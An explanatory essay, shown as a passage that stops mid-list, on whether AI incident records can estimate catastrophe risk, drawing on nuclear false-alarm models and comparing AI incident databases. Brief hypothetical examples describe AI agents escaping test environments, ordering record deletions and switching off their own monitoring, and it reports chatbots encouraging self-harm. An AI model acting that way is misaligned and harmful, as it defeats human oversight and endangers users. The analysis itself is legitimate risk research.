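# Can AI incident records be used to estimate the probability of catastrophe?

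## From counting events to estimating a catastrophe

An AI incident record is a collection of events in which an AI system contributed to harm or, in some collections, nearly did. Most public collections draw on news reports, and a few laws now require companies to report their worst failures to a regulator. Analysts in other fields use such records to estimate probabilities. An insurer, for example, uses past accidents among similar drivers to price a new driver's policy. Estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe, meaning an event that kills a large share of humanity or permanently ends human control of its future, is much harder because no such event has happened and the records contain only less severe incidents.

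### Counted events and arguments

Nuclear war poses a similar problem that people have studied for longer. States have used nuclear weapons in only one war, but there have also been false alarms, crises and accidents that could have started another. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) compiles a dataset of 60 such incidents. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses American false alarms from 1977 to 1983 in a model of nuclear war starting by mistake. Such estimates are frequency-anchored, meaning that at least one number in the calculation comes from a frequency base, a set of counted past events.

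The record shows how often alarms and crises arise, but estimating how likely a crisis is to lead to a nuclear launch, or a launch to full-scale war, still requires judgement. Historians also disagree about how close the incidents came to nuclear war. Baum and colleagues, who do not give a probability themselves, note that some scholars think many came quite close, while another finds no close call since the Second World War.

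AI estimates mostly lack even the partial anchor. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, distinguish three ways to defend a probability: induction from past cases, deduction from a trusted model of the world, and personal judgement. They find no suitable past cases and no adequate model for human extinction caused by AI, which leaves judgement. Their main evidence is a months-long forecasting tournament in late 2022, in which participants tried to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median forecasting specialist put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the forecasting specialists gave figures too small to see on the chart. The participants' written reasons contained stories about persuasion or seizure of resources,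 and little quantitative modelling. These estimates are argument-driven because there are hardly any events to count, so they change when someone finds an argument more or less convincing.

In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) tried several reference classes (sets of past events that resemble the one in question) and got starting probabilities for AI-caused extinction by 2070 from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. He takes this as a non-speculative case for concern. It may be one, but the top of that range is more than 1,600 times the bottom, so the estimate depends mostly on the choice of class, which people make by argument.

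Another defence of numerical forecasts is that they create track records. *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that these make it possible to see who predicts AI progress well. That seems right for AI progress, but a habit of overrating rare disasters such as extinction is close to undetectable. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters who both know the true odds of everything, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other is better.

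Aviation is the usual model for AI incident records. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), the aviation industry explicitly inspired the AI Incident Database, a public collection that Sean McGregor started. Researchers already use such collections as data. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) cites studies that sorted 321 and 283 reported incidents into types of privacy risk and system failure, on the assumption that reported incidents reflect real harms. Sorting incidents requires much less complete records than estimating a rate does, because a taxonomy can still hold when nine in ten cases are missing, if the rest are typical.

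The hope of estimating a rate of catastrophe from incident records rests on an idea from accident engineering. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) points out that the partial failures that precede accidents are far more common than accidents, so studying them can reduce uncertainty about how likely an accident is. An industry that has had no disasters can still collect data on these partial failures.

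### The terms

The examples in this table are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI incident | An event in which an AI system played a part in harm; some databases add near misses | A chatbot encourages a user to injure himself, and he does |
| Near miss | An event that could have led to serious harm had a safeguard, a person or luck not stopped it | A software agent orders the deletion of a hospital's records, and a technician cancels the order |
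| Precursor | An event that completes part of a sequence which, if completed, would be a catastrophe or major accident | An agent breaks out of its test environment and goes no further |
| Exposure | The amount of use during which harm could occur | Driverless cars cover 50 million miles in a year |
| Harm rate | Harmful events per unit of exposure | Two injury crashes per million miles |
| Reporting probability | The chance that an event which happened ends up in a given record | One injury crash in ten reaches the database |
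| Escalation probability | The chance that a precursor goes on to become the catastrophe or major accident | One escaped agent in 10,000 ends human control for good |
| Catastrophe | An event that kills a large share of humanity or permanently ends human control of its future | A pathogen that someone designed with AI help kills a third of humanity |

In practice, definitions of an AI incident differ on whether harm must have occurred. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), the AI Incident Database includes "near harm" events, while the OECD and the European Union's AI Act require actual harm. Legislators also set the threshold for disaster far below extinction. An early version of New York's RAISE Act set it at death or serious injury to 100 people, or a billion dollars of damage.

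The terms "near miss" and "precursor" overlap, and people often use them interchangeably. The National Academy of Engineering's *A Note on Definitions* (2004) treats a near miss as an especially severe precursor, because the sequence of events was only one event short of an accident. The escaped agent in the table is a precursor to loss of control but hardly a near miss, since much more would have to happen before control was lost.

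### What goes into a count

A rising number of recorded incidents does not by itself mean that AI is getting more dangerous. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, single out three quantities that a raw count runs together. Written as an identity:

recorded count = exposure × harm rate × reporting probability

Suppose that people hold 100 million conversations with a chatbot in one year, that one conversation in 100,000 does harm, and that 1% of harmful conversations reach a database. That gives 1,000 harmful conversations and 10 entries. The next year, use triples to 300 million conversations and the harm rate stays the same, but journalists have taken an interest in the subject and the reporting probability triples to 3%. There are now 3,000 harmful conversations and 90 entries. The count has risen ninefold, although the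 average conversation is as safe as before.

The number of recorded incidents can also stay flat while the harm rate rises. If use and the harm rate both double and the reporting probability falls to a quarter of its old value, the database still gains 10 entries in each year.

Mengesha and colleagues estimated that American users sought support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The chatbot encouraged the user, or failed to discourage them, in roughly 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of conversations tripled, but the number of harmful ones grew by a factor of only 1.7, so the rate of harm per conversation fell to about 55% of its earlier level. Over the same period, matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from two to twelve, so anyone who read only the entries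 would have seen a sixfold increase in harm.

These figures are rough because they extrapolate from OpenAI's data on its own users to every company's chatbots. The researchers' uncertainty model also gave only 58.6% weight to the interpretation that use rose while harm per use fell. Still, with two entries for about 2.4 million harmful conversations, the estimated reporting probability is about one in a million. This kind of harm seldom makes the news unless somebody is physically hurt.

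Not knowing the reporting probability may not matter much when estimating a trend. If the probability is the same in both years, it cancels when one count is divided by the other, and Mengesha and colleagues rely on this when they compare periods. Estimating the probability of a catastrophe, however, requires the actual number of events. If the reporting probability could be anything from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000, the number of events behind a given count is uncertain by a factor of a hundred.

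### From a record to a probability

The simplest way to use an incident record is to count the catastrophes in it and divide by the number of years. For nuclear war, this gives one event, the Second World War, in 72 years as of 2018. Baum and colleagues explain why they do not trust this figure. That war began before the bomb existed, and when it ended only one country had the bomb, so nobody had to fear nuclear retaliation. The danger in any year also depends on the politics of that year. Several later incidents might have led to nuclear war, which suggests a higher rate. And a large enough war might leave nobody to count it, so anyone able to check the record will always find no such war in it. The count for AI catastrophe is zero, and this last problem applies at least as strongly.

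Counting precursors gets around the empty record:

catastrophe rate = precursor rate × escalation probability

Nuclear power regulators do this routinely for a much smaller disaster. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes the procedure. Analysts screen the events that plant operators are required to report, then use a model of the particular plant to estimate the probability that each serious event would have led to reactor core damage. An event generally counts as a precursor if that probability is at least one in a million, and as a "significant" precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. The escalation probability comes from an engineering model of pumps, valves, power supplies and operators.

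A hypothetical AI example shows that the difficulty lies in estimating how likely a precursor is to become a catastrophe. Suppose a record yields 20 precursors a year, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe. The annual rate is then 0.002. If the rate λ stays constant, the probability of at least one catastrophe in t years is 1 − exp(−λt), which is about 2% over ten years. If the chance per precursor is instead 1 in a million, the ten-year probability falls to about 0.02%, even though the precursor count is just as accurate.

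Analysts can also use incident records to estimate how often events more severe than any on record will occur. They place events on a severity scale, an agreed ranking by harm done or nearly done, plot how often each level occurs, and extend the curve beyond the most severe event so far. Asteroid impacts are the standard example of this method working. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that observers have seen thousands of small impacts and physicists can relate an impact's energy to its frequency, so they can infer how often very large impacts occur without having seen one. Narayanan and Kapoor think the method works for asteroids because the system is purely physical, and they do not expect it to work for AI, where the unknowns lie in technical progress and governance.

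### What a usable record must supply

These methods can inform an estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe only if the record provides events that can be counted, a known exposure, a known probability that an event is reported, a ranking of events by how close they came to catastrophe, and a causal path that the events share with the catastrophe.

Software incidents are harder to count than plane crashes, each of which is a single event. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether one model giving the same bad answer to thousands of people is one incident or thousands. This choice can outweigh every other factor in an estimate. In the self-harm case, Mengesha and colleagues found 77 matches for 2025 in the OECD's incident monitor, but three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and composite stories.

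Measuring exposure requires choosing a unit. Miles suit cars and conversations may suit chatbots, but for an agent that could escape human control, it is unclear whether to count tasks, hours of running time or copies. Companies hold most of the relevant figures, so *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends audit data from the organisations that deploy AI as the most direct way to get denominators. Exposure to deliberate misuse is even harder to measure, because attackers do not declare their attempts and most failed attempts go unreported.

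The probability that an incident is reported probably varies with the type of incident. News-based databases are more likely to include acute, dramatic events reported in English, so a correction that suits deaths will be wrong for less visible failures. Near misses are even harder to correct for. Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted system for collecting them in AI, although mature high-risk industries collect them routinely. When the unreported share is unknown, an analyst can still put bounds on the true figure, but the bounds widen as that share grows, as *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* notes.

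Ranking events by closeness to catastrophe requires some account of how the catastrophe would unfold, which reactor analysts have. The National Academy of Engineering warned in 2004, though not about AI, that for new or immature technologies it may be impossible to define precisely which precursors should be reported. A high reporting threshold then misses failures nobody foresaw, while a low one overwhelms analysts with false alarms.

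People disagree most about whether today's incidents and a catastrophe would share a causal path. A chatbot that invents a legal citation and an agent that switches off its own monitoring are both AI failures, but only the agent has done something that a loss of human control would plausibly involve. If catastrophe would come from faults already visible today, such as weak oversight or badly specified goals, in systems with more power to act, then some current incidents are early steps on the same path. Narayanan and Kapoor think the central uncertainties are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people could keep control of it. On that view, even a complete record with every event correctly ranked for harm could be a count of events that aren't steps toward catastrophe.

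## How nuclear near misses are turned into probabilities

The model by Barrett and colleagues is the most detailed attempt to estimate the probability of nuclear war from counts of false alarms. It covers only wars that start when the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches missiles in what its leaders believe is retaliation. It excludes deliberate first strikes and unauthorised launches.

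### From a sensor to the president

NORAD is the North American command that watches for attacks. When its satellites or radars pick up a possible missile launch, operators hold a Missile Display Conference and investigate. Most alarms end there. If a different kind of sensor confirms the signal, NORAD calls a Threat Assessment Conference. If it then has high confidence in the warning, it calls a Missile Attack Conference, which brings in the president and the secretary of defense. They have to decide whether to launch before incoming warheads could disable the chain of command.

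There were 999 display conferences between 1977 and 1983, ranging from 43 to 255 a year. Over the same period there were only six threat assessment conferences, two in each of three years. About one display conference in 170 therefore escalated to a threat assessment conference. No American alarm is known to have led to a Missile Attack Conference.

William Odom, military assistant to the president's national security adviser, describes one of the rarer conferences in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980). In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched missiles from the Kuril Islands. The launch was not an attack, and such launches were not unusual, but the projected path of one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

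Even these counts depend on definitions. The Harvard Crimson reported 148 display conferences about possible attacks between January 1979 and June 1980, plus 3,703 routine ones and five threat assessment conferences. Two of the five took place in 1979, which leaves three for the first half of 1980, more than the model's data contain for any full year. The mismatch may come from a computer-generated warning on 6 June 1980, which would raise that year's count of serious alarms from two to three if included. It was almost identical to one that had triggered a threat assessment conference three days earlier. According to The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), the 6 June warning stayed below that level, although some bomber crews started their engines.

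### The formula

Barrett and colleagues treat false alarms as a Poisson process, meaning that alarms arrive at random, independently of one another and at a constant average rate. Such processes are easy to combine. If several kinds of alarm can start a war, their rates add up. If only a fraction of alarms pass some further step, the rate of those that do is the original rate times that fraction. The yearly rate of mistaken launches is therefore

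λ = Σᵢ xᵢ × pᵢ₁ × pᵢ₂ × …

where xᵢ is the yearly rate of alarms of type i, and each p is the probability that such an alarm passes one of the remaining steps. For a single type of alarm, Baum and colleagues write the core of the model as

λ = (rate of false alarms) × P₁ × P₂ × P₃

P₁ is the probability that a display conference leads to a threat assessment conference, P₂ is the probability that a threat assessment conference leads to a missile attack conference, and P₃ is the probability that the leaders then launch.

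A fault tree is a diagram that starts from the disaster and works back through the combinations of events that could produce it. Where several conditions must all hold, their probabilities multiply. Where any one of several routes is enough, their rates add. This tree has separate branches for ordinary false alarms and for a terrorist nuclear attack that one country blames on the other, and it also separates calm periods from crises. The terrorism branches contribute little to the total.

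In calm periods, an alarm needs confirmation from a second kind of sensor before anyone treats it as serious. In a crisis, NORAD in effect gave intelligence about the other side's intentions the same weight as a sensor, so one sensor plus a tense political situation was enough. Barrett and colleagues therefore assume that in a crisis any display-conference alarm becomes serious if operators fail to resolve it in time. The probability that they fail is exp(−w/y), where w is the time available for a decision and y is the average time to resolve an alarm.

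Their most likely value for y is 3.5 minutes. An apparent attack on the United States by land-based missiles would leave operators about 20 minutes, so they would fail to resolve only about 0.3% of such alarms. An apparent submarine attack would leave them a little over three minutes, and they would fail to resolve about 40%. For Russia, the most likely decision time in the submarine case is effectively zero.

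The assumed frequency of crises comes from history. There was one in 50 years if only the Cuban missile crisis is counted, and there were three on a broader count. Each lasts between 13 and 30 days. At one crisis in 50 years, the average is about ten hours of crisis per year, yet crises account for about half the total risk in the main results.

Barrett and colleagues ran the model 10,000 times, each time drawing the uncertain inputs from their assumed ranges. The median annual probability of a mistaken launch was 0.9%, with a 90% interval from 0.02% to 7%. The mean was 2%, because a minority of runs gave much higher values. Over a decade at a constant rate, the 90% interval corresponds to a chance of a mistaken launch between 0.2% and roughly 50%. If leaders would never believe an alarm in calm times, the median annual probability falls to 0.3%, and the interval runs from 0.001% to 5%.

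### Counted inputs and judged inputs

| Input | Value in the model | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Display conferences per year | 43 to 255 | American counts, 1977–83 |
| Threat assessment conferences per year | 0 or 2 | American counts, 1977–83 |
| Yearly probability of a crisis | Most likely 2%, at most 6% | One to three past events, depending on what counts as a crisis |
| Time to resolve an alarm | 1 to 6 minutes | Earlier analysts' models |
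| Probability that a threat assessment conference leads to a missile attack conference | Falls as harmless conferences accumulate | A formula for events that have not happened |
| Probability of launch after a missile attack conference, in calm | Average of 1 in 3 | One case |
| The same probability in a crisis | Anything from 0 to 1, average of 1 in 2 | No cases |
| Rate of nuclear terrorism | Wide range | A 2005 survey of experts |

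The same formula gives both the launch probabilities and the probability that a conference goes up a level. An analyst first treats every value of p, the unknown probability of the event, as equally plausible. After n opportunities in which the event did not happen, the probability density for p becomes (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ, and the average value of p is 1/(n + 2).

*Appendix and Supplement to “Analyzing and Reducing the Risks”* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) gives n as 1 for the decision to launch in calm times. The single case is from January 1995, when Russian radar operators picked up a Norwegian research rocket that resembled a submarine-launched missile. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had activated the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear launch. For crises, n is 0. The same formula would give 1 in 3 for any event that has had one opportunity to happen and didn't,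 so the figure contains almost no information about how leaders behave.

Barrett and colleagues also seem to count the Norwegian rocket in only one of the two estimates where it belongs. They treat it as roughly equivalent to a missile attack conference when they estimate the probability of a launch. But when they estimate the probability that an alarm reaches that level, they use the formula for events that have never happened. Counting the rocket there too would roughly double that probability.

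A rough calculation with average values shows how much work the formula does. Six threat assessment conferences in seven years, doubled on the assumption that Russia's record is similar, is about 1.7 a year, or 63 over the 37 years that the model covers. The formula then gives each conference a 1 in 65 chance of going up a level:

1.7 × 1/65 × 1/3 ≈ 0.009 per year

If serious false alarms had been twice as common and equally harmless, there would have been 127 of them, and the result would be 3.4 × 1/129 × 1/3, again about 0.009. More alarms create more opportunities for disaster, but each one that ends harmlessly also lowers the estimated chance that the next will escalate. Barrett and colleagues report a milder version of this effect in their sensitivity test, where cutting the number of false alarms lowers the risk less than proportionally. The calm-period estimate therefore depends much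 less on the number of alarms than on the length of the period without a war and the assumed probability of a launch.

An earlier and simpler model by the engineer Martin Hellman, which Baum and colleagues summarise, has the same structure. Hellman counted three events in about 50 years that could have started a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis, and one of them did. He had no record from which to estimate the probability that such a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, so he assumed a range of 10% to 50%. He used the same range for the probability that one use leads to full-scale war. Multiplying the steps together gives a probability of full-scale war between 0.02% and 0.5% a year, and the 25-fold spread comes entirely from the two steps based on judgement. Hellman (2020) later tried to estimate the yearly probability only to an order of magnitude, and called 10% almost surely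 too high.

### Fragile system or working safeguards?

A false alarm that leads nowhere can support opposite conclusions about the risk of catastrophe. After the alarms of June 1980, Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote to President Carter that the automated parts of the warning system might produce misleading signals from time to time. But in the same memo, as quoted by Time, he wrote that there was "no chance" that anyone would take irretrievable action on ambiguous computer information. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) summarises Brown as expecting "human safeguards" to prevent a crisis. Colonel Odom was one of the people in that role when, at four in the morning on 3 October 1979, he took a call about a false report of a missile launch off Oregon. In the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), he wonders how to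 use the remaining four or five minutes.

Both men could be right, because they were talking about different factors in the formula. Finding out that false alarms are more common than expected raises the estimated rate of precursors. If all one knows about an alarm is that it didn't lead to war, that can only lower the estimated probability of escalation. Suppose someone thinks the system is equally likely to be fragile, with a 10% chance of war per alarm, or resilient, with a 0.1% chance. One harmless alarm lowers the probability that the system is fragile from 50% to 47%, and after 59 harmless alarms it is 0.2%.

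The case for fragility has to rest on how each alarm stopped, which differs a great deal among the incidents collected by Baum and colleagues. In November 1979, a technician loaded a training tape into an operational computer, which then displayed a massive Soviet attack. Satellites and radars showed nothing, and the conference ended after six minutes. The safeguard worked as designed, even though missile crews went on high alert in the meantime.

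In October 1962, radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile was about to hit Florida. The radars that could have checked the report were not operating, and the operators discovered their mistake when there was no explosion at the expected time. The episode is evidence of fragility because no safeguard had caught the error before then. In 1960, when the rising moon set off a new radar system, NORAD doubted the warning partly because the Soviet premier was visiting New York. That reasoning was sensible, but it depended on a visit that was not part of any safety system.

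The main protection in the 1979 case weakens in a crisis. A record of alarms that officers resolved in calm conditions, with time to compare satellites and radars, supports Brown's confidence about such conditions, but it is much weaker evidence about a week like the one in which the Florida report came in.

### Sixty incidents and no escalation

Baum and colleagues model 14 scenarios for nuclear war, covering far more than false alarms. Six lead to an intentional first strike, through conventional wars and crises that escalate deliberately or inadvertently. The other eight begin when a state mistakenly believes it is under nuclear attack, because of a false alarm or an accidental, unauthorised or terrorist detonation. Of the 60 incidents in their dataset, all but the Second World War ended without nuclear war.

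Suppose that each of n incidents had the same probability p of becoming a nuclear war and that the outcomes were independent. The probability that none did is (1 − p)ⁿ. Values of p that make this less than 5% are ones we can reject with 95% confidence, which leaves

p < 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The limit is 4.9% for 60 incidents and 5.0% for 59. So if the incidents were comparable and independent, the probability of escalation would be below about 5%.

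This is a high upper limit, because sixty incidents in 72 years at 4.9% each would mean a nuclear war about every 25 years. Treating 72 years without an escalation as 72 trials, with no near-miss data, limits the annual probability to about 4.1%, and multiplying the near-miss rate by 4.9% gives practically the same number. Barrett and colleagues do the calculation for a 37-year period and get a limit of 8% a year, which they admit many readers will find too high to be a useful test. Near misses lower the limit on the annual probability only if analysts know something about how likely each one was to escalate, beyond the fact that it didn't.

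The assumption that the incidents are comparable is doubtful. In one incident on the list, the captain of the Soviet submarine B-59 ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo while American ships dropped practice depth charges around the submarine. In another, Islamic State tried to buy "red mercury", a nuclear material that does not exist. In a third, a 2018 text message wrongly warned people in Hawaii of an incoming missile.

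When incidents differ, the 5% limit applies only to their average. Suppose the Cuban missile crisis had a 50% chance of ending in nuclear war and the other 58 incidents had none. The average would be under 1%, which is within the limit, but it would badly understate the risk from another crisis of that kind. If only ten of the incidents could really have led to war, the limit for those ten is 26%.

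The assumption that the incidents are independent is also doubtful. Five entries come from the two weeks of the Cuban missile crisis: the crisis itself, the B-59, a supposed launch order in Okinawa, the Florida report, and an incident in which a bear set off an alarm and bombers in Wisconsin nearly took off. A sixth followed a few days later. These events shared leaders, alert levels and political pressures, so surviving all of them is much weaker evidence than surviving six separate crises. The 1973 Arab-Israeli war also appears twice, once for Israeli actions and once for American ones.

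### Secrecy and hindsight

The alarm data stop in 1983 because NORAD has chosen not to release false alarm rates since the mid-1980s. Barrett and colleagues therefore had to assume that the old figures still held three decades later, and that Soviet and Russian systems behaved much like the American one. Baum and colleagues expect their list to include a larger share of American incidents than of other countries' incidents because the United States is relatively open.

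Even the American record is incomplete. The Senate Armed Services Committee (1980) investigated the false alerts and prepared a classified and an unclassified report, but new information about the alarms of 1977 to 1980 was still coming out in 2022. The dataset has no entry for the October 1979 alarm that woke Odom, although that alarm escalated to a threat assessment conference.

Whether people count an event as a near miss also depends on whose account they believe. In one account of the B-59 incident, the second captain, Vasili Arkhipov, prevented a nuclear launch by refusing his consent, but the submarine's communications officer said the crew never came close to firing the torpedo on purpose. The Okinawa launch order may never have existed. President Truman claimed that he had forced Soviet troops out of Iran in 1946 with an ultimatum, but a later researcher found no sign of one.

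Analysts' judgments can also change. Barrett's *False Alarms, True Dangers* (2016) states that the United States and the Soviet Union came dangerously close to war in 1983, when Soviet leaders misread a NATO exercise called Able Archer. Two years later Barrett co-wrote the dataset, and its entry on Able Archer leaves open how close the two countries came.

Deciding which incidents to include creates similar problems. The Baum dataset has one entry for a foiled plot to steal uranium in Ukraine in 2015, but its note on that entry mentions at least 714 thefts or losses recorded by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Including them all would make the list more than ten times longer and apparently push the escalation probability below 0.5%, even though nobody would have learned anything about nuclear war.

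The conference data are better in this respect because officers sorted the alarms at the time, under a standing procedure and before anyone knew which ones would later attract attention. The 6 June 1980 warning shows that the officers had some discretion, but disagreement over one alarm in a year is a smaller problem than not agreeing on which events belong on the list.

### Would anyone be left to count?

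Baum and colleagues distrust a simple count of nuclear wars partly because a large enough war would leave nobody to do the counting. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue more generally that observed frequencies systematically understate the risk of catastrophes that kill all observers. Their examples are natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. If people would find no such catastrophe in their past whether the risk had been 1% or 90%, it seems they can learn nothing about the risk from its absence.

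One reply is that nuclear war would leave survivors. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, accepts that it could kill billions of people but sees no credible scenario in which humanity dies out. If he is right, most worlds that had suffered a nuclear war would still contain people who knew about it, and the absence of nuclear war from our history would be ordinary evidence about how likely it is.

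Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, goes further and argues that unobservable histories do not bias estimates from the historical record, even when the catastrophe would kill everyone. *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* tests this claim on a simplified Cold War. A billion people live before it, and another billion live afterwards if humanity survives. The risk of extinction is either low (10%) or high, and the two are equally likely at the outset.

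Under one common rule, people should reason as if they were drawn at random from everyone who ever lives in their world. If the high risk is 90% and the low risk is 10%, the probability of finding oneself alive after the Cold War is then 0.9 × ½ = 0.45 under the low risk and 0.1 × ½ = 0.05 under the high risk. Another rule, which gives extra weight to worlds with more people, produces the same ratio of nine to one. Under either rule, someone living after the Cold War should reduce the probability of the high risk from 50% to 10%.

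The objection works only if people take their own existence for granted before they examine the evidence. The calculation above seems the better approach, since a dangerous world is less likely to contain anyone who could examine the evidence. Even if the objection held, it would undermine only the inference from the absence of war. It wouldn't affect the counts of false alarms, since false alarms don't kill anyone.

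### A count at one end and a judgement at the other

Better records would not have settled the most important number, the chance that the Cuban crisis would lead to war. President Kennedy told his aide Ted Sorensen that during the crisis he had put the chance that the Soviets would go to war at between one in three and even. Twenty-six years later, his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the risk at up to 1 in 100. Both men had attended the same meetings, yet their figures differ by a factor of at least 33. Scouras notes that neither knew about the B-59 when he made his estimate, and thinks one can argue for either figure even with what historians know now.

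The last step in the nuclear models therefore remains a judgement, but analysts can still use the initial count to see where alarms come from, identify which step stops them, and compare policies. In the model by Barrett and colleagues, if both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median annual probability would fall from 0.9% to 0.3%, because operators would have longer to resolve an alarm. That comparison also depends on the model's assumptions, but some of the guesswork affects both figures equally. Barrett and colleagues advise readers to give more weight to ranges and overall trends than to specific values.

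Even the counted part of the estimate depended on unusual conditions. A single organisation watched for one kind of event around the clock and followed a fixed procedure that recorded how far each alarm went. An estimate for AI that copied this method would need similar conditions, and would still face the problem of the final step.

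## Which AI failures get recorded

The main public collections of AI failures depend on journalists to notice an event and then on volunteers, editors or language models to decide whether to record it. No one monitors AI systems the way NORAD monitored for missiles. Laws in the European Union, California and New York require companies, or soon will, to report their own failures, but only serious ones. All these records have large gaps, and the gaps follow patterns that limit what anyone can infer from the number of recorded failures.

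### Three public databases

The AI Incident Database depends on submissions from the public. Most are news articles, but contributors also send court filings, academic papers and social media posts. Human editors decide which submissions become entries. When Mengesha and colleagues examined the database in 2026, it had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named people. Most contributors submit articles they happen to come across, although some run keyword searches. The yearly count of incidents therefore depends partly on what these volunteers read.

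Editors of the AI Incident Database classify a submission as an incident only if it describes a specific event in which someone was harmed or nearly harmed. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, also ask editors to check that the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The system need not have malfunctioned, so a scam that uses a cloned voice can qualify. Editors record what their sources allege and don't investigate whether it is true. They put hazards that have not yet led to an event in a separate category called issues.

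The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, automates nearly all of this work. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events, about 1,000 of which concern AI. Language models then pick out incidents, in which AI contributed to harm, and hazards, in which it plausibly could have. The models label each article separately, and the event takes the most common label. If two of the three articles about an event are labelled as describing a hazard, the event is recorded as a hazard, so the classification can depend on how newspapers present the story.

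The OECD introduced this procedure in November 2024 to replace older machine-learning methods, and then began relabeling its earlier entries. Until it finishes, a trend that spans that date may partly reflect the change of method.

The AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository also takes submissions from the public. According to Sidhu and colleagues, it defines an incident as a sudden event that becomes public and causes or could cause harm. This definition excludes failures that companies keep to themselves and, read literally, harms that build up slowly.

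### Which near misses qualify

All three collections can include events that did no harm. The OECD's hazard category is the broadest, since it includes circumstances that could plausibly lead to harm even if nothing has come close to going wrong. The AI Incident Database's rule is much narrower. Its editors accept a near miss if a chain of events could readily have led to harm and something outside the system stopped it. A robot's dangerous movement counts if a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the abnormal movement itself and shuts down, because then a built-in safeguard worked as intended.

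That rule is reasonable for a database of harms, but it leaves out many cases in which a safeguard worked, and a risk analyst needs to count those to estimate how often safeguards fail. Most of NORAD's missile display conferences ended because operators followed a standard procedure and found nothing. Atherton and McGregor treat human operators and organisational routines as possible parts of an AI system, so their rule would probably exclude most events of that kind. Yet Barrett and colleagues needed those conferences to estimate how often an alarm passed from one stage to the next.

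News reports also often leave it unclear whether an event was a near miss. In an older set of labels for 100 entries in the AI Incident Database, reviewers classed 41 as having caused harm and 15 as near misses, and could not tell for the other 44. People who design reporting systems tend to want near misses included. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses a working definition that covers them, but reports that there was no consensus on what an AI incident is as of July 2025.

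### How many incidents there are

The AI Incident Database lists 362 incidents for 2025, up 55% from 233 for 2024. It held 1,140 incidents in total when Anti-Corruption Report published *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* in 2025, and 1,597 by 27 July 2026. Editors date incidents by when they happened when possible, so the 2025 figure may rise as they add older cases.

The OECD's monitor is several times larger. Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in it. It grew by about 330 entries a month in 2025, and by 435 in one month in early 2026. The OECD reports an average of about 10 a day in one place and 30 a day in another, and the monthly totals are much closer to the lower figure.

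The overlap between the databases gives a first idea of how much each one misses. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined the records from all three databases as of early September 2026, screened the OECD's for actual harm and grouped those that described the same incident. This left 9,001 separate incidents since 2016. The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC supplied 2,872 of them, and the OECD's monitor supplied the other 6,129. The AI Incident Database, which researchers use most often as data, holds fewer than one in five of these publicly reported incidents.

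The AI Incident Database seems to miss a larger share of some kinds of incident than others, so analysts probably can't correct its counts by multiplying them all by the same constant. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 incidents in which AI harmed children or plausibly could have. They took 1,143 from the OECD, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. The OECD's monitor has about six times as many incidents as the AI Incident Database overall, but it supplied 24 times as many to this collection. Some of that difference may come from how the researchers assigned incidents that appeared in more than one source. Even so, a correction factor that suits the whole database could be badly wrong for one type of harm.

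### Six filters between an event and an entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an AI failure must pass through to reach a public database: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. For example, an incident in which a chatbot encourages a suicidal teenager to hurt himself would have to pass through all six.

- **Detection.** Somebody has to be able to notice the harm. The conversation is private, and if the boy closes the window and merely feels worse, nobody else may ever know.
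- **Attribution.** Somebody has to recognise that AI played a part. If he dies, his parents may not know that he had been talking to a chatbot.
- **Recording.** Evidence has to exist and survive. He may have deleted the conversation, or his parents may be unable to unlock his phone.
- **Disclosure.** The evidence has to reach someone who will report it. The parents might sue or call a journalist, or they might want privacy.
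- **Capture.** The database has to pick up the report. A volunteer has to see the article and submit it, or the OECD's news service has to include the outlet.
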